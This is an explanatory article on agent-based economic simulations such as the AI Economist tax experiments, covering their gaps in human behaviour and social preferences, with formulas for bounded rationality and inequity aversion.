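# What simulated economies leave out: human behaviour, concern for others, real wages and scale

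## How a simulated economy works, and the gaps its builders named

A simulated economy is a computer program, which economists call an agent-based model, in which many software agents work, trade and pay taxes. The program works out each agent's decisions, and economy-wide results such as total output or inequality arise from how the agents interact. Researchers use these models mainly to try out policies, because a government can rarely experiment with a real tax system and historical data cover only the policies that some country adopted.

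Farmer (2025), in *Quantitative agent-based models*, describes three steps in simulating an economy. First, the modeller picks the agents that matter, such as households, firms or banks, and gives each one a method for making decisions. Second, the modeller builds software that mimics the markets and institutions in which the agents meet. Third, the modeller runs the simulation. At every time step, the agents take in information and make decisions, and the program computes the consequences, which become part of the information for the next time step. Mainstream macroeconomic models usually start by solving for the decisions that would be best for each household or firm. An agent-based model doesn't need this solution, and its agents may pursue a goal without any guarantee of reaching it.

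Tax analysts already have large models called microsimulations. According to Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?*, a microsimulation computes the tax bill of every person in a file of anonymised tax returns and uses estimates from earlier research to account for people's reactions, such as a small drop in reported income when rates go up. These estimates hold up for small reforms but become harder to check as a reform moves further from the current system. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) traces this concern to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a relationship measured under one set of rules may fail under the next. Some simulations try to address this problem by using agents that can adapt to a new tax.

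### Four ways for an agent to decide

With fixed rules, the modeller writes the behaviour down directly. Farmer gives the example of a house seller who looks up recent sales of comparable houses and asks about 5% more. If the house has not sold after a month or so, the seller cuts the price by about 10%, and keeps cutting until the house sells or comes off the market. Rules like this need very little computing time. Most economists object that they are ad hoc, and Farmer agrees that they are, though data, surveys and experiments can help in choosing them.

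In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error instead of following written rules. An agent starts with random actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward. The modeller doesn't have to guess how a worker would respond to a higher tax, but must specify what the worker wants. A well-trained agent pursues that goal more consistently than any person would, and Brookings describes such agents as "preternaturally rational".

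In behavioural cloning, a program learns to copy real decisions from records of them, without using a reward. Mi and colleagues trained simulated households this way on data about individual households, and the distribution of consumption levels in the simulation overlapped with the observed one by 94.9%. Copying ties the agents to what people really did, but it is limited because the records contain no examples of how people behave under a tax that has never been imposed.

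A language-model agent makes decisions through a large language model, which receives a text description of the agent's situation and returns a choice. In EconAgent, a 2024 system by Li and colleagues, each agent has its own skills and wealth and decides how much to work and consume. The simulation collects taxes and adjusts the interest rate according to fixed rules. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations of this type, includes a version of EconAgent with 100 agents and 240 simulated months. In *LLM Economist* (2025), the agents are personas sampled from census-based figures on income and demographics, so the modeller doesn't have to design utility functions by hand.

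A modeller can also combine the methods. *EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a platform on which users choose the economic roles, such as households, firms, banks and governments, and the method that drives each one.

### The Gather-and-Build world

The best-known economy of reinforcement-learning agents is the AI Economist, which a team from the software company Salesforce and Harvard University presented in April 2020. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) calls the simulated world Gather-and-Build. Four agents move about a 25-by-25 grid, which water divides into four quadrants with few crossings. Each agent sees only the 11-by-11 window of cells around itself. A full run lasts 1,000 time steps, and at each step an agent can move one cell, place an order on the market, build a house or do nothing.

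Wood and stone appear at random on certain cells, and an agent collects a unit by stepping onto it. An agent can use one unit of each to build a house, which stays on the map and blocks other agents. The builder immediately receives 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 or 22.2 coins, depending on a skill number the program assigns at the start. The simulation doesn't include the buyers, so the price never falls, no matter how many houses the agents build.

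Agents can also trade wood and stone for coins. Each posts offers to buy or sell one unit at a whole-number price from 0 to 10 coins. The program matches these offers as a stock exchange would, at the price of whichever came first. Suppose two agents are offering stone, one for 3 coins and the other for 7, when a third bids 8. The program pairs the bid with the cheaper offer, and the stone sells for 3 coins. Trade allows the agents to specialise in roles that nobody programmed. After training without taxes, the two least skilled agents gave up building and lived by selling materials, while the most skilled one bought materials and built.

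The 1,000 steps fall into ten tax periods of 100 steps each. At the start of each period, the simulated government, or social planner, sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The cut-offs come from the 2018 US federal schedule, with one coin standing for 1,000 dollars. At the end of the period, the program taxes what each agent earned in it and shares the revenue equally among all four agents. For example, if they earned 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins and the rate were a flat 20%, they would pay 2, 4, 6 and 28 coins. Each would then get back 10 of the 40 coins collected, leaving them with 18, 26, 34 and 122.

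### What the agents and the planner maximise

Each agent's reward comes from a utility function, a formula that scores how well off the agent is:

u = (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) − l

Here c is the number of coins the agent holds, l is the total labour it has spent, and η (eta) controls how quickly extra coins lose value. Zheng and colleagues set η to 0.23, so one more coin adds about 0.59 to the utility of an agent with 10 coins, but only about 0.35 to that of an agent with 100. Labour counts in full, at 2.1 units for building a house, 0.21 for a move or for gathering, and 0.05 for a trade. The reward at each step is the change in u, so an agent learns to keep working as long as the coins it expects outweigh the effort. The formula does not include any other agent's coins or labour.

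The planner pursues equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the sum of everyone's coins. Equality comes from the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all have the same and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. To compute it, take the gap in coins between every two agents, count each pair in both orders, add up the gaps, and divide by twice the number of agents times the total number of coins. With N agents the index can reach only (N − 1)/N, which is 0.75 for four, so the team rescaled it:

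equality = 1 − Gini × N / (N − 1)

In the example above, the Gini index is 0.5 before tax and equality is 0.33. After tax and redistribution, they are 0.4 and 0.47. The total is 200 coins both times, so the planner's score rises from 67 to 93. But the agents may work less once taxed. If total income fell below about 143 coins, with each agent's share unchanged, the score would be lower than with no tax. The planner therefore has to balance equality against total income. The score doesn't include effort, so if everyone worked twice as hard for slightly more coins, and equality stayed the same, it would still rise.

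### Two-level learning

The agents and the planner learn at the same time, which is called two-level learning. In the inner loop, the agents adjust their work and trade to the taxes they face, and in the outer loop, the planner adjusts the taxes in response to what the agents do. The planner can observe coins, materials and market orders, but not the agents' skill, labour or utility function, so it has to learn by experiment how they react. Training it against agents whose behaviour is fixed would make little sense, because a tax designer needs to know how agents react to taxes.

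Training is unstable because the planner and the agents each keep changing the conditions in which the other learns. An untrained planner sets taxes more or less at random, and an agent that loses most of its income to such a tax may learn that working is never worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents without taxes first. They then introduced taxes with a cap on the marginal rate, gradually raising the cap from 10% to 100%. They also added a term to the planner's training that favours varied choices, so that the planner would not settle on one tax schedule too early.

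Even with these precautions, no theorem guarantees that training ends in an equilibrium, a state in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, concludes that "convergence" in most of this literature means only that further training no longer changes the agents' behaviour.

### What the AI Economist found

In the main 2020 result, the learned tax system scored 16% higher on equality times productivity than the next best system, which used a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula calculates the best marginal tax rate at each income level from the distribution of incomes, the weight society places on people at different incomes, and the elasticity, which measures how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. Compared with an economy without taxes, the learned system raised equality by 47% and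 lowered productivity by 11%, even though the agents gamed it by earning a lot in some tax periods and little in others. The team also tested one learned tax schedule on paid human players.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, repeated the work with a more carefully tuned Saez baseline. The gain over the Saez formula was now 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. A standard regression on the simulated incomes put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula performed best with a value of about 3, so the team used that. They attribute much of the mismatch to trade. When the planner raised the tax on an income bracket that only the most skilled agent reached, that agent bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled agents lost income. The Saez formula leaves out this effect because it treats each person's response as independent of everyone else's.

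The 2021 work also tests the planner against a known answer. In a one-step economy, 100 agents each choose once how many hours to work, and nobody's choice affects anyone else's. The Saez formula is optimal under these conditions, and the planner learned nearly the same tax schedule and reached about the same welfare. This is good evidence for the learning method, but it does not show whether a world of wood and stone resembles a labour market. Rawat calls the tax result suggestive rather than decisive, because the ranking of tax systems depends on the welfare goal and on the actions the program allows. For example, a taxpayer in Gather-and-Build cannot emigrate, retrain or hide income.

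### The gaps, and what fidelity means

Zheng and colleagues named the main gaps themselves, in the conclusion of the 2020 paper:

- The simulation contains no human behavioural factors. Training pushes every agent towards the highest utility it can find, and in 2021 the team repeated that they had considered only rational behaviour.
- It also lacks interactions between people, "including other-regarding utilities", meaning that one person's well-being can depend on what others get. The agents affect each other through the market, the tax pot and blocked paths, and they never communicate.
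- The economy is small.
- Skill, and the pay attached to it, is a limited representation of real working life. Highly skilled workers do not earn the same hourly wage in every industry, and in some professions skill is hard even to define.

The builders proposed using real economic data and larger-scale reinforcement learning to fill these gaps. Brookings asked for much more, including markets for jobs, housing, education, finance and care, and warned that even a very accurate virtual economy would not by itself produce realistic agents.

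How much any of these gaps matters depends on the question being asked, so fidelity is best understood as how closely a simulation matches the real economy in the respects relevant to that question. Farmer advises modellers to include only as much realism as they need, since irrelevant detail can do harm. One of his models of the financial system has just two agents, a bank that invests with borrowed money and a fund that does not. These are enough to show how a common rule for limiting risk can produce booms and crashes about ten years apart. To study the housing market in Washington DC, he and his co-authors simulated as many as 100,000 households, all different.

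A single model can also suit one use and fail another. Mi and colleagues report a 94.9% overlap for their economic world model, but only in how consumption is spread across households. Changes in what individual households did, especially in their hours of work, were harder to predict, and so were sudden turning points such as the 2020 pandemic. An analyst who needs a realistic spread of consumption could start from such a model, but it would be much less useful for predicting which households would cut their hours after a tax rise.

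Researchers can reasonably use the Gather-and-Build simulation to study whether a planner can learn good taxes while taxpayers adapt, or how a tax on the richest agent can affect the poorest through trade. A finance ministry cannot use it to decide the top rate of income tax. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their conclusions were not meant for any real economy, and that deciding how realistic a simulation must be to guide policy would require widespread consultation.

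## Where people depart from agents that maximise a payoff

People pursue their goals less consistently than the trained agents in Gather-and-Build, so a tax that works on the agents may not work on people. Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2020 by paying people to play in the simulation under a tax schedule that the planner had learned from artificial agents alone.

### The experiment on Mechanical Turk

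The team recruited players in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Four people played in each episode, each controlling one agent on the map that the artificial agents had used. Each player had a fixed skill and a randomly chosen starting corner. An episode lasted five minutes and contained ten tax periods. Each group played one episode under each of four tax systems: no tax, US federal rates, the Saez formula and the learned schedule. The order was random because players improved with practice, and in a fixed order they would have tended to do best under the last system.

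Players received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10, at a rate of 6 cents per unit of utility. They earned $11.26 on average for about half an hour. Since the bonus rose with coins after tax and fell with labour, players had a financial reason to pursue the same goal as the agents. All had practised in qualifying rounds, which gave no information about taxes.

The first of two batches had 58 participants and 57 episodes, with groups made up of whoever was free when an episode ended. The second had 57 participants and 68 episodes, and each group stayed together through all four tax systems. Some players lost their connection or did not move around the map, so the team dropped every episode with total output below 1,000 coins, which removed six from the first batch and eight from the second.

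The team called the learned schedule "Camelback" because of its shape. It had higher rates than the other systems for incomes between 39 and 160 coins. In the simulation the planner could change its rates from one tax period to the next, but the players faced a single fixed schedule.

### What the team changed for human players

The team removed trade from the experiment because people could not use any of the trading screens it tried well enough. Without a market, taxes cannot affect other players through prices, which is the effect that the Saez formula leaves out. The experiment therefore could not show whether the planner's way of handling this effect works on people.

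The team also made moving and gathering free for the human players. Only building carried a labour cost, which the team set 50% higher than in the simulation to compensate. For the players, this cost was a deduction from a bonus. A real worker deciding whether to take an extra shift weighs pay against tiredness or time with family, without being told what these are worth in coins. We therefore learn little from the experiment about how people trade income against leisure, which is what a tax designer most needs to know.

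The screen also displayed how many more houses a player could profitably build in the current tax period. With this aid, results varied less between trials and players understood the economy better. But the display did the hardest part of the calculation for them, which is to find the current tax bracket, apply its rate to the income from one more house, and compare what is left with the effort of building it. A player who reads the answer off the screen cannot misjudge the tax rate as a taxpayer can.

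Finally, the players produced much less than the agents, so the team divided the income cut-offs by three. A bracket that began at 39 coins for the agents began at 13 for people. The change applied to every tax system, which kept the comparison between them fair. However, it required knowing how much people would earn in the new setting. A government that introduces a tax can't run the economy first and then adjust the brackets to fit the incomes it observes.

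### What the players did, and how encouraging it is

In the first batch, the learned schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no tax. The paper's text says it also did better than the US federal rates, but the caption of the corresponding figure calls the two only competitive. For the second batch, the team reports a measure of welfare that weights each player's utility by the inverse of their final coins, so someone with 50 coins counts twice as much as someone with 100. The learned schedule scored significantly higher on this measure than all three alternatives.

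Unlike the trained agents, the players also blocked one another from reaching wood and stone, and some found ways to trap another player in a corner. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing market, since a player who cannot trade has less to gain from other people's work, and partly to a common intuition that fencing off resources is beneficial. Some of it may have been spite, which would reflect preferences rather than poor calculation. Blocking had hardly mattered in the simulation where the planner learned to set taxes, but among human players it lowered utility and made output vary widely between episodes.

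Zheng and colleagues call the transfer encouraging. Their planner had no economic theory, no estimate of how strongly people respond to taxes and no human data, yet its tax schedule was competitive with one from an established formula. The two schedules were also quite different, so the planner had not simply reproduced the formula's result.

This is a fair point, but several features of the test weaken it. Beating an untaxed economy on equality times productivity is easy, because sharing out the revenue raises equality by itself, as in the earlier example of a flat 20% tax. The Saez formula is a harder comparison, and the 16% advantage over it in the simulation did not reappear with people. The team also notes that schedules from planners that chose more randomly transferred less well to people, which suggests that some human results influenced the choice of schedule.

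Dropping episodes with low output is also a problem, because output is one of the two factors in the score. A lost connection can cause low output, but so can a tax that makes players give up, or four players who spend five minutes blocking one another. The statistical test for the first batch also compares participants, although the four players in an episode share one score, so the data contain fewer independent observations than participants.

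The experiment shows that people with a clear goal and a clear display respond to taxes enough like the agents for a learned schedule to remain usable. In the 2022 journal version of their work, Zheng and colleagues argued that rational agents are a good assumption for taxation in general, because the stakes are high and the situation repeats. To check this claim, it helps to list the main ways people fall short of maximising and assess how much each matters for a tax.

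### Formulas for limited rationality

Bounded rationality is decision-making limited by attention, knowledge, foresight or computing ability. Each limit below changes a different part of an agent's calculation, and a modeller can combine these limits.

**Noisy choice.** The agent usually picks good options but sometimes makes mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability of choosing option a is

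P(a) = exp(U(a)/λ) / Σ exp(U(b)/λ)

where U is the utility of an option, the sum runs over all available options b, and λ (lambda) is called the temperature. Suppose one option is worth 10 and another 9. With a temperature of 0.2 the agent picks the better one 99% of the time, with a temperature of 1 it does so 73% of the time, and with a temperature of 5 only 55%. If every agent chooses in this way and correctly expects the others to do the same, the result is a quantal response equilibrium.

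**Present bias.** An ordinary patient or impatient agent multiplies utility by a factor δ (delta) for every period of delay. A present-biased agent also multiplies everything that lies in the future by a factor β (beta) below 1:

value today = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

This can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose a training course requires 8 units of effort in one month and brings 10 units of benefit in the next, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. A month before the start, the agent values the course at 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4 and plans to take it. When the month arrives, the effort counts in full but the benefit is still discounted, so the value falls to 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1 and the agent puts the course off. With β = 1 this reversal cannot happen, however small δ is.

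**Misperceived tax rates.** The agent maximises correctly but uses a wrong rate. Consider a worker with an hourly wage w and a marginal tax rate τ (tau), the rate on the last dollar earned. An extra hour is worth working as long as the pay the worker keeps, (1 − τ)w, exceeds the effort. If the effort cost of the last hour rises with hours h as ψh^(1/ε), the best choice is

h = ((1 − τ)w / ψ)^ε

Here ψ (psi) sets how unpleasant work is, and ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of hours with respect to take-home pay. The worker values every dollar equally, which keeps the sums simple.

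Suppose the wage is $20, the marginal tax rate is 40%, ε is one third, and ψ is such that the best choice is 40 hours a week. Lower brackets apply to the first part of the worker's pay, so the average tax rate is only 20%. The worker mistakes this for the marginal rate and believes that another hour brings in $16 after tax, when it brings in $12. The formula then gives 40 × (0.8/0.6)^(1/3), or about 44 hours. The four extra hours earn about $48 after tax but require effort equivalent to $56. Thinking the marginal rate is half its true value leads the worker to work 10% more hours, but the resulting loss is equivalent to only about $8 a week, or 1% of gross pay.

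**Adjustment costs.** The agent knows the best choice but moves to it only if the gain is larger than the cost of moving, k. Suppose the same worker now reads the tax schedule correctly and works 40 hours, and the government raises the marginal rate from 40% to 45%. The best choice falls to 38.9 hours, but moving there would gain the worker only about 57 cents a week. Anyone who has to negotiate with an employer or look for another job to change their hours will probably leave them at 40. If the rate goes up by ten points instead of five, the gain from adjusting is about $2.30, roughly four times as much. Small errors do little harm, and the loss grows with the square of the error, because near the best choice the take-home pay from the last hour is worth almost exactly as much to the worker as the effort of working it.

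### How taxpayers respond to real tax rates

A progressive tax schedule has kinks, incomes at which the marginal rate jumps. If people maximise, some should earn exactly the income at a kink, because earning another dollar is worth the effort at the lower rate but not at the higher one. Economists call the resulting pile-up in the income distribution bunching. Saez (1999), in the first version of *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, showed that in theory the amount of bunching is proportional to the elasticity, so economists should be able to estimate from tax returns how strongly people respond to tax rates.

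Taxpayers bunch very little at kinks, the incomes where the marginal tax rate changes. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found bunching only at the income where US income tax starts and around the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low-paid workers. At the tax credit's kink, only the self-employed bunched. They have more control over the income they report, and Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion can account for the pattern. Some of the clearest evidence that people respond to marginal rates may therefore reflect how much income they report rather than how much they work.

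The missing bunching may mean that people hardly care about tax rates, or that they care but small obstacles keep them from acting. Chetty (2009) proposed the second explanation in *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions*, where he calls obstacles such as adjustment costs and inattention "frictions". He calculates that a taxpayer who moved exactly to a kink would typically gain less than 1% of consumption. Ignoring the US Tax Reform Act of 1986 and keeping the old hours would also have cost all but top earners little, less than 2% of their income a year. Studies of the reform found short-run responses only among top earners, as one would expect if people act when enough money is at stake.

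Chetty then asked which elasticities would fit the existing evidence if people tolerate losses of up to 1% of after-tax earnings. Fifteen seemingly contradictory estimates of how hours and taxable income respond all fit a single underlying elasticity, after allowing for these losses, of between 0.28 and 0.54. The smallest tolerated loss that could reconcile the estimates was 0.5% of earnings, which implied an elasticity of 0.33. Studies of hours worked had often measured responses close to zero.

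Frictions should matter much less for the decision whether to work at all. A person cannot adjust that choice by an hour or two, so ignoring a tax change costs 5 to 10% of income for many US reforms. Studies do find clear effects of taxes on employment, with an average elasticity of 0.25. A simulation that adds the same inertia to every decision would wrongly weaken these effects as much as the effects on hours worked.

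Chetty's figures also show that people have little reason to calculate their hours carefully, even when their total tax bill is large, because the gain from fine-tuning those hours is usually small. Trained agents respond to such small gains. Their elasticity of about 0.87 in the 2021 version of Gather-and-Build is more than twice Chetty's estimate for people. The two numbers come from very different economies, so the ratio means little in itself, but the direction matters because a planner that learns from agents that respond strongly will tend to set lower tax rates than it would for people who respond weakly.

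The size of the error also depends on the time horizon. Chetty points out that in many models frictions mainly delay the response, and the underlying elasticity determines how large it eventually becomes. A planner fitted to the first year after a reform could therefore conclude that high tax rates do little harm, before people have reduced their hours. Chetty's method assumes that the basic model of labour supply is right apart from frictions, and the version he used leaves out borrowing limits, uncertainty and the skills that people gain by working. It also could not explain why employment moves so much over the business cycle.

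### Learning agents with built-in limits

Reinforcement learning can accommodate these limits, because a modeller can change what an agent sees or what it gets rewarded for and then train it as usual. Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a habit, written as a probability q(a) for every action a, and charged it for departing from the habit. If π(a) is the probability with which the agent actually chooses a, the agent maximises

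expected utility − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/q(a))

The sum is zero when the agent follows its habit exactly and grows as its behaviour departs from that habit. When λ is zero, the agent simply maximises its payoff, and when λ is very large, it acts on habit alone. If the habit gives every action the same probability, the best behaviour follows the noisy-choice formula above, with λ as the temperature.

Training perfect agents and adding random errors afterwards doesn't work, because the agents never learn to respond to other agents' mistakes. Evans and Ganesh explain this with rock-paper-scissors. Against a perfect opponent, an agent can do no better than choose each move a third of the time. If its opponent always plays scissors, it should always play rock, but it can learn this only if it meets such an opponent during training. Similarly, a firm that has only ever competed with perfect rivals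 will not learn to exploit customers or competitors who make mistakes.

People differ in how far they depart from maximising, so each agent gets its own λ, drawn from a bell curve. The modeller calibrates only two numbers for the whole population, the curve's average and its spread. Evans and Ganesh did this for three kinds of laboratory experiment, mostly with students. They repeatedly split the data in half, calibrated on one half and measured the error on the other.

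| Experiment | Fully rational solution | Standard learning agents | Agents with calibrated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Two competing firms | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Three competing firms | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Price forecasting | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

*Average prediction error (root mean squared error) on held-out data, from Evans and Ganesh.*

The supply chain shows where the large errors come from. Two retailers each need 50 units, but the supplier has only 90 and divides them in proportion to what each retailer requests. Each retailer therefore has a reason to ask for more than it needs, and the rational solution is for both to request the maximum of 100. Standard learning agents found this solution. The students exaggerated far less, most often asking for between 60 and 80. In the experiments with competing firms, the rational quantity was the most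 common choice, but it made up at most about a fifth of decisions.

These are large improvements for two extra parameters. But the calibrated values came from the same experiment as the test data, so the results do not show that limits measured in one situation apply in another. None of the experiments involved taxes, and in all of them the students made the same kind of decision with simple, explicit payoffs, so a tax simulation would need its own data.

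*Tax Credits and Household Behavior* (Dwarakanath, Dong and Vyetrenko, 2024) studies short-sighted households in an economy with a firm, a central bank and a government, using the simulator described in *ABIDES-Economist* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2024). Three households had discount factors of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9 per quarter. The most patient household therefore gave a reward at the end of the ten-year simulation about 67% of its full weight, while the most impatient gave it less than 2%. The government paid a tax credit either every quarter or once a year.

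The more short-sighted households saved less and consumed more, as expected. When the credit arrived once a year, the most patient household spent more after the first payment and worked fewer hours in the quarters when it was paid. The more impatient households showed no jump in spending, because they already consumed a lot in every quarter. These results should not be taken as a prediction about present-biased people, because the simulated households discount the future at a constant rate, with no β, so they are impatient but never go back on their plans. Dwarakanath and colleagues chose this form of discounting because it suits standard learning algorithms.

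In a second experiment, the team gave the simulated households an unexpected credit. The household with the least savings relative to its spending increased its consumption the most. A JPMorgan Chase report had found the same pattern among real customers, using a dataset of 2.4 million households. The team treats this match as validation of the simulator, but it is weak validation. The simulated household had low savings because the team had given it a stronger taste for consumption, whereas a real family may have low savings because it earns little. The results also match only in direction, not in size, and the team did not calibrate the simulator to real economic time series.

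Firms can also depart from maximising profit. Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, started from an economy of 1,000 workers and 100 consumer-goods firms that follow simple rules. For example, a firm raises its price a little if it has sold everything and charges less than the average. The team then replaced between 1 and 20 of these firms with learning agents that maximise profit.

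The learning firms found three strategies, depending on the market. When shoppers compared the prices of only two firms, a single learning firm produced very little and charged extremely high prices. When shoppers compared five, it set its price just below its competitors' and took a large share of the market, which drove some rule-following firms into bankruptcy. With three or more learning firms that shared what they learned, undercutting was no longer profitable, and they produced moderate amounts at the market price. Total output was higher than in the original economy in every case, but the economy was less stable when the learning firms undercut the others and more stable when they had to compete with one another on equal terms.

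The effect of one clever firm depended on how many others were clever, and the economy with two such firms did not lie halfway between the economy with none and the economy with five. This makes it hard to treat limited rationality as random noise that averages out. The analogous case in a tax simulation would be a few well-advised taxpayers among many who do no tax planning. A planner trained only with well-advised taxpayers would misjudge how much revenue it loses to tax planning and who ends up paying.

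Learning agents do not start out as perfect maximisers. In *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2025), households have to learn from experience how much their savings will be worth to them later. With this one change, an otherwise standard model reproduces two documented patterns in household spending that are hard to explain with fully informed, rational households, even ones that cannot borrow freely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (2021) measures how rational an agent is at any stage of training. A perfect maximiser satisfies certain equations about spending now and spending later, and the measure is how far the agent's behaviour is from satisfying them.

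But a modeller can also get irrational agents by accident. Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2024), in *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents*, compared agents that all learn at the same time with agents trained by a method that searches for an equilibrium by improving one agent's strategy at a time. The agents that learned at the same time had more to gain by switching strategy, so they had stopped further from the best they could do. These errors come from the algorithm, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble the errors people make.

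### The objection that anything can be made to fit

Many economists distrust bounded rationality because there are so many versions of it. Maximising a given payoff is a definite task, but there are countless ways to fall short. A modeller who can choose freely among noise, impatience, misperception and inertia, and adjust the strength of each, can fit almost any data after seeing it. Chetty accepts this point for frictions, since without some restriction on perceptions or adjustment costs, any observed response is compatible with any underlying elasticity.

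Chetty's solution is to limit the size of people's mistakes without specifying their cause. Once we assume that nobody loses more than 1% of earnings by failing to adjust, the data can again rule out some elasticities. If nobody responded to a reform that would cost them 10% of their income to ignore, that would be strong evidence that the underlying elasticity is low. The 1% limit is a judgement, which Chetty says may vary between applications, but it is a single number that others can see and dispute.

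Evans and Ganesh rely on few parameters and on testing against held-out data. Their model includes perfect rationality as a special case, so calibration could have produced perfectly rational agents if they had fitted best. It never produced these, or identical agents. The same work also shows how easily a model can grow. In the experiment with two firms, the students oddly favoured quantities such as 15 and 25. The model missed this until Evans and Ganesh added a habit of favouring round numbers, which greatly improved the fit. They rightly left this change out of their comparison because they had made it after seeing the data.

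A modeller who assumes perfect rationality also has to choose what the agents want, how quickly extra money loses value for them, how much they dislike work and how far ahead they look. In Gather-and-Build, for example, a different value of η, which sets how quickly extra money loses value, would have changed how the agents responded to taxes. The objection is a good reason to test every behavioural assumption, including the assumption that people maximise.

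A harder problem is that the limits can change with the policy. Someone who ignores a rise of two percentage points may well notice one of twenty, since the loss from ignoring a change grows with its square. A simulation with a fixed level of inattention, calibrated on small reforms, would understate the response to a large one. This is Lucas's concern applied to attention. One remedy is to let agents choose what to attend to, with a penalty for attention, which economists call rational inattention. *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (2022) builds this into reinforcement learning, but states that it does not cover every kind of human irrationality. Present bias, for example, concerns how people value the future and would remain even if there were no penalty for attention.

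Outside the laboratory, the gains from more realistic behaviour have been modest so far. *S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting what 1,060 real households spent in a year, one using fully rational households and the other using decision rules that a language model had learned from survey data. The learned rules reduced the average error by only 3.42%, and their average forecast was still 19.7% below actual spending.

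## Agents that care what others get

An agent's utility in Gather-and-Build depends only on its own coins and labour. For the same labour, an agent with 40 coins is therefore equally well off whether the others have 20 coins each or 200. Only the planner's objective includes equality.

A government can have good reasons to redistribute even if everybody is selfish. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2023), in *Optimal Taxation and Other-Regarding Preferences*, mention two: a dollar adds less to a rich person's utility than to a poor person's, and a government may give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. Other-regarding preferences are separate from these reasons. They are the taxpayers' own concern for what others get, so they can change how much people work, what they give away and whom they obstruct.

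### Altruism, envy and other motives

Suppose a worker's pay stays the same while a colleague gets a rise. An altruistic worker is pleased, because their utility increases with what others get. An envious worker is unhappy only if the colleague now earns more than they do. A worker who cares about status dislikes the rise either way, because it widens the colleague's lead or narrows their own. An inequity-averse worker dislikes gaps in both directions, so they welcome the rise if the colleague still earns less than they do and resent it if the colleague was already ahead.

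How much a worker motivated by reciprocity values a colleague's payoff depends on how the colleague has behaved. *Why social preferences matter* distinguishes reciprocity from ordinary strategic cooperation. A reciprocal person responds to friendly or hostile acts even when doing so brings no later gain. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* represents this with a single number for a person's emotional state, positive for gratitude and negative for resentment, which affects how the person values someone else's payoff.

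These motives lead to different reactions to the same tax. An altruist is less opposed to paying if the money goes to other people, whereas an envious person may support a tax on richer people even if it raises no revenue.

### The Fehr-Schmidt formula

The best-known formula for inequity aversion comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people share fairly in some experiments and act selfishly in others. In their model, person i has the utility

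U_i = x_i − α_i/(N − 1) × Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i/(N − 1) × Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here x is a person's payoff, N is the number of people, and the sums run over everyone except person i. The first sum totals the gaps to people who have more, and α (alpha) sets how much these gaps hurt. The second totals the gaps to people who have less, weighted by β (beta). Dividing by N − 1 keeps the total effect from growing with group size.

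Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. Someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead, which seems implausible. A negative β would describe people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist, but left them out because they hardly affect the outcomes of these experiments. The same formula can also describe envy (β = 0) or altruism (a negative α), but it can't describe reciprocity, because it doesn't include intentions, only payoffs.

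Suppose the four agents in Gather-and-Build each build one house, earning 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins, and all have α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The lowest earner is 2, 5.2 and 10.9 coins behind the others, or about 6 on average. It loses half of that, which leaves a utility of 8.3. The highest earner is 8.5 coins ahead on average and loses a quarter of that, which leaves a utility of 20.1.

| Coins earned | Utility | Value of an extra coin to the agent | Effect of that coin on the other three combined |
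|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 | 8.3 | 1.50 | +0.25 |
| 13.3 | 11.1 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 16.5 | 14.9 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| 22.2 | 20.1 | 0.75 | −0.50 |

*The Fehr-Schmidt formula applied to four agents with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, leaving out labour.*

An extra coin also brings the lowest earner one coin closer to each of the others, so it is worth 1.5 coins to that agent. For the highest earner, an extra coin widens every gap and is worth only 0.75. Its β therefore reduces its incentive to work as much as a 25% tax would, but raises no revenue. With the formula for hours of work from the previous section and an elasticity of one third, the highest earner would work about 9% less than a selfish agent with the same pay, and the lowest earner about 14% more.

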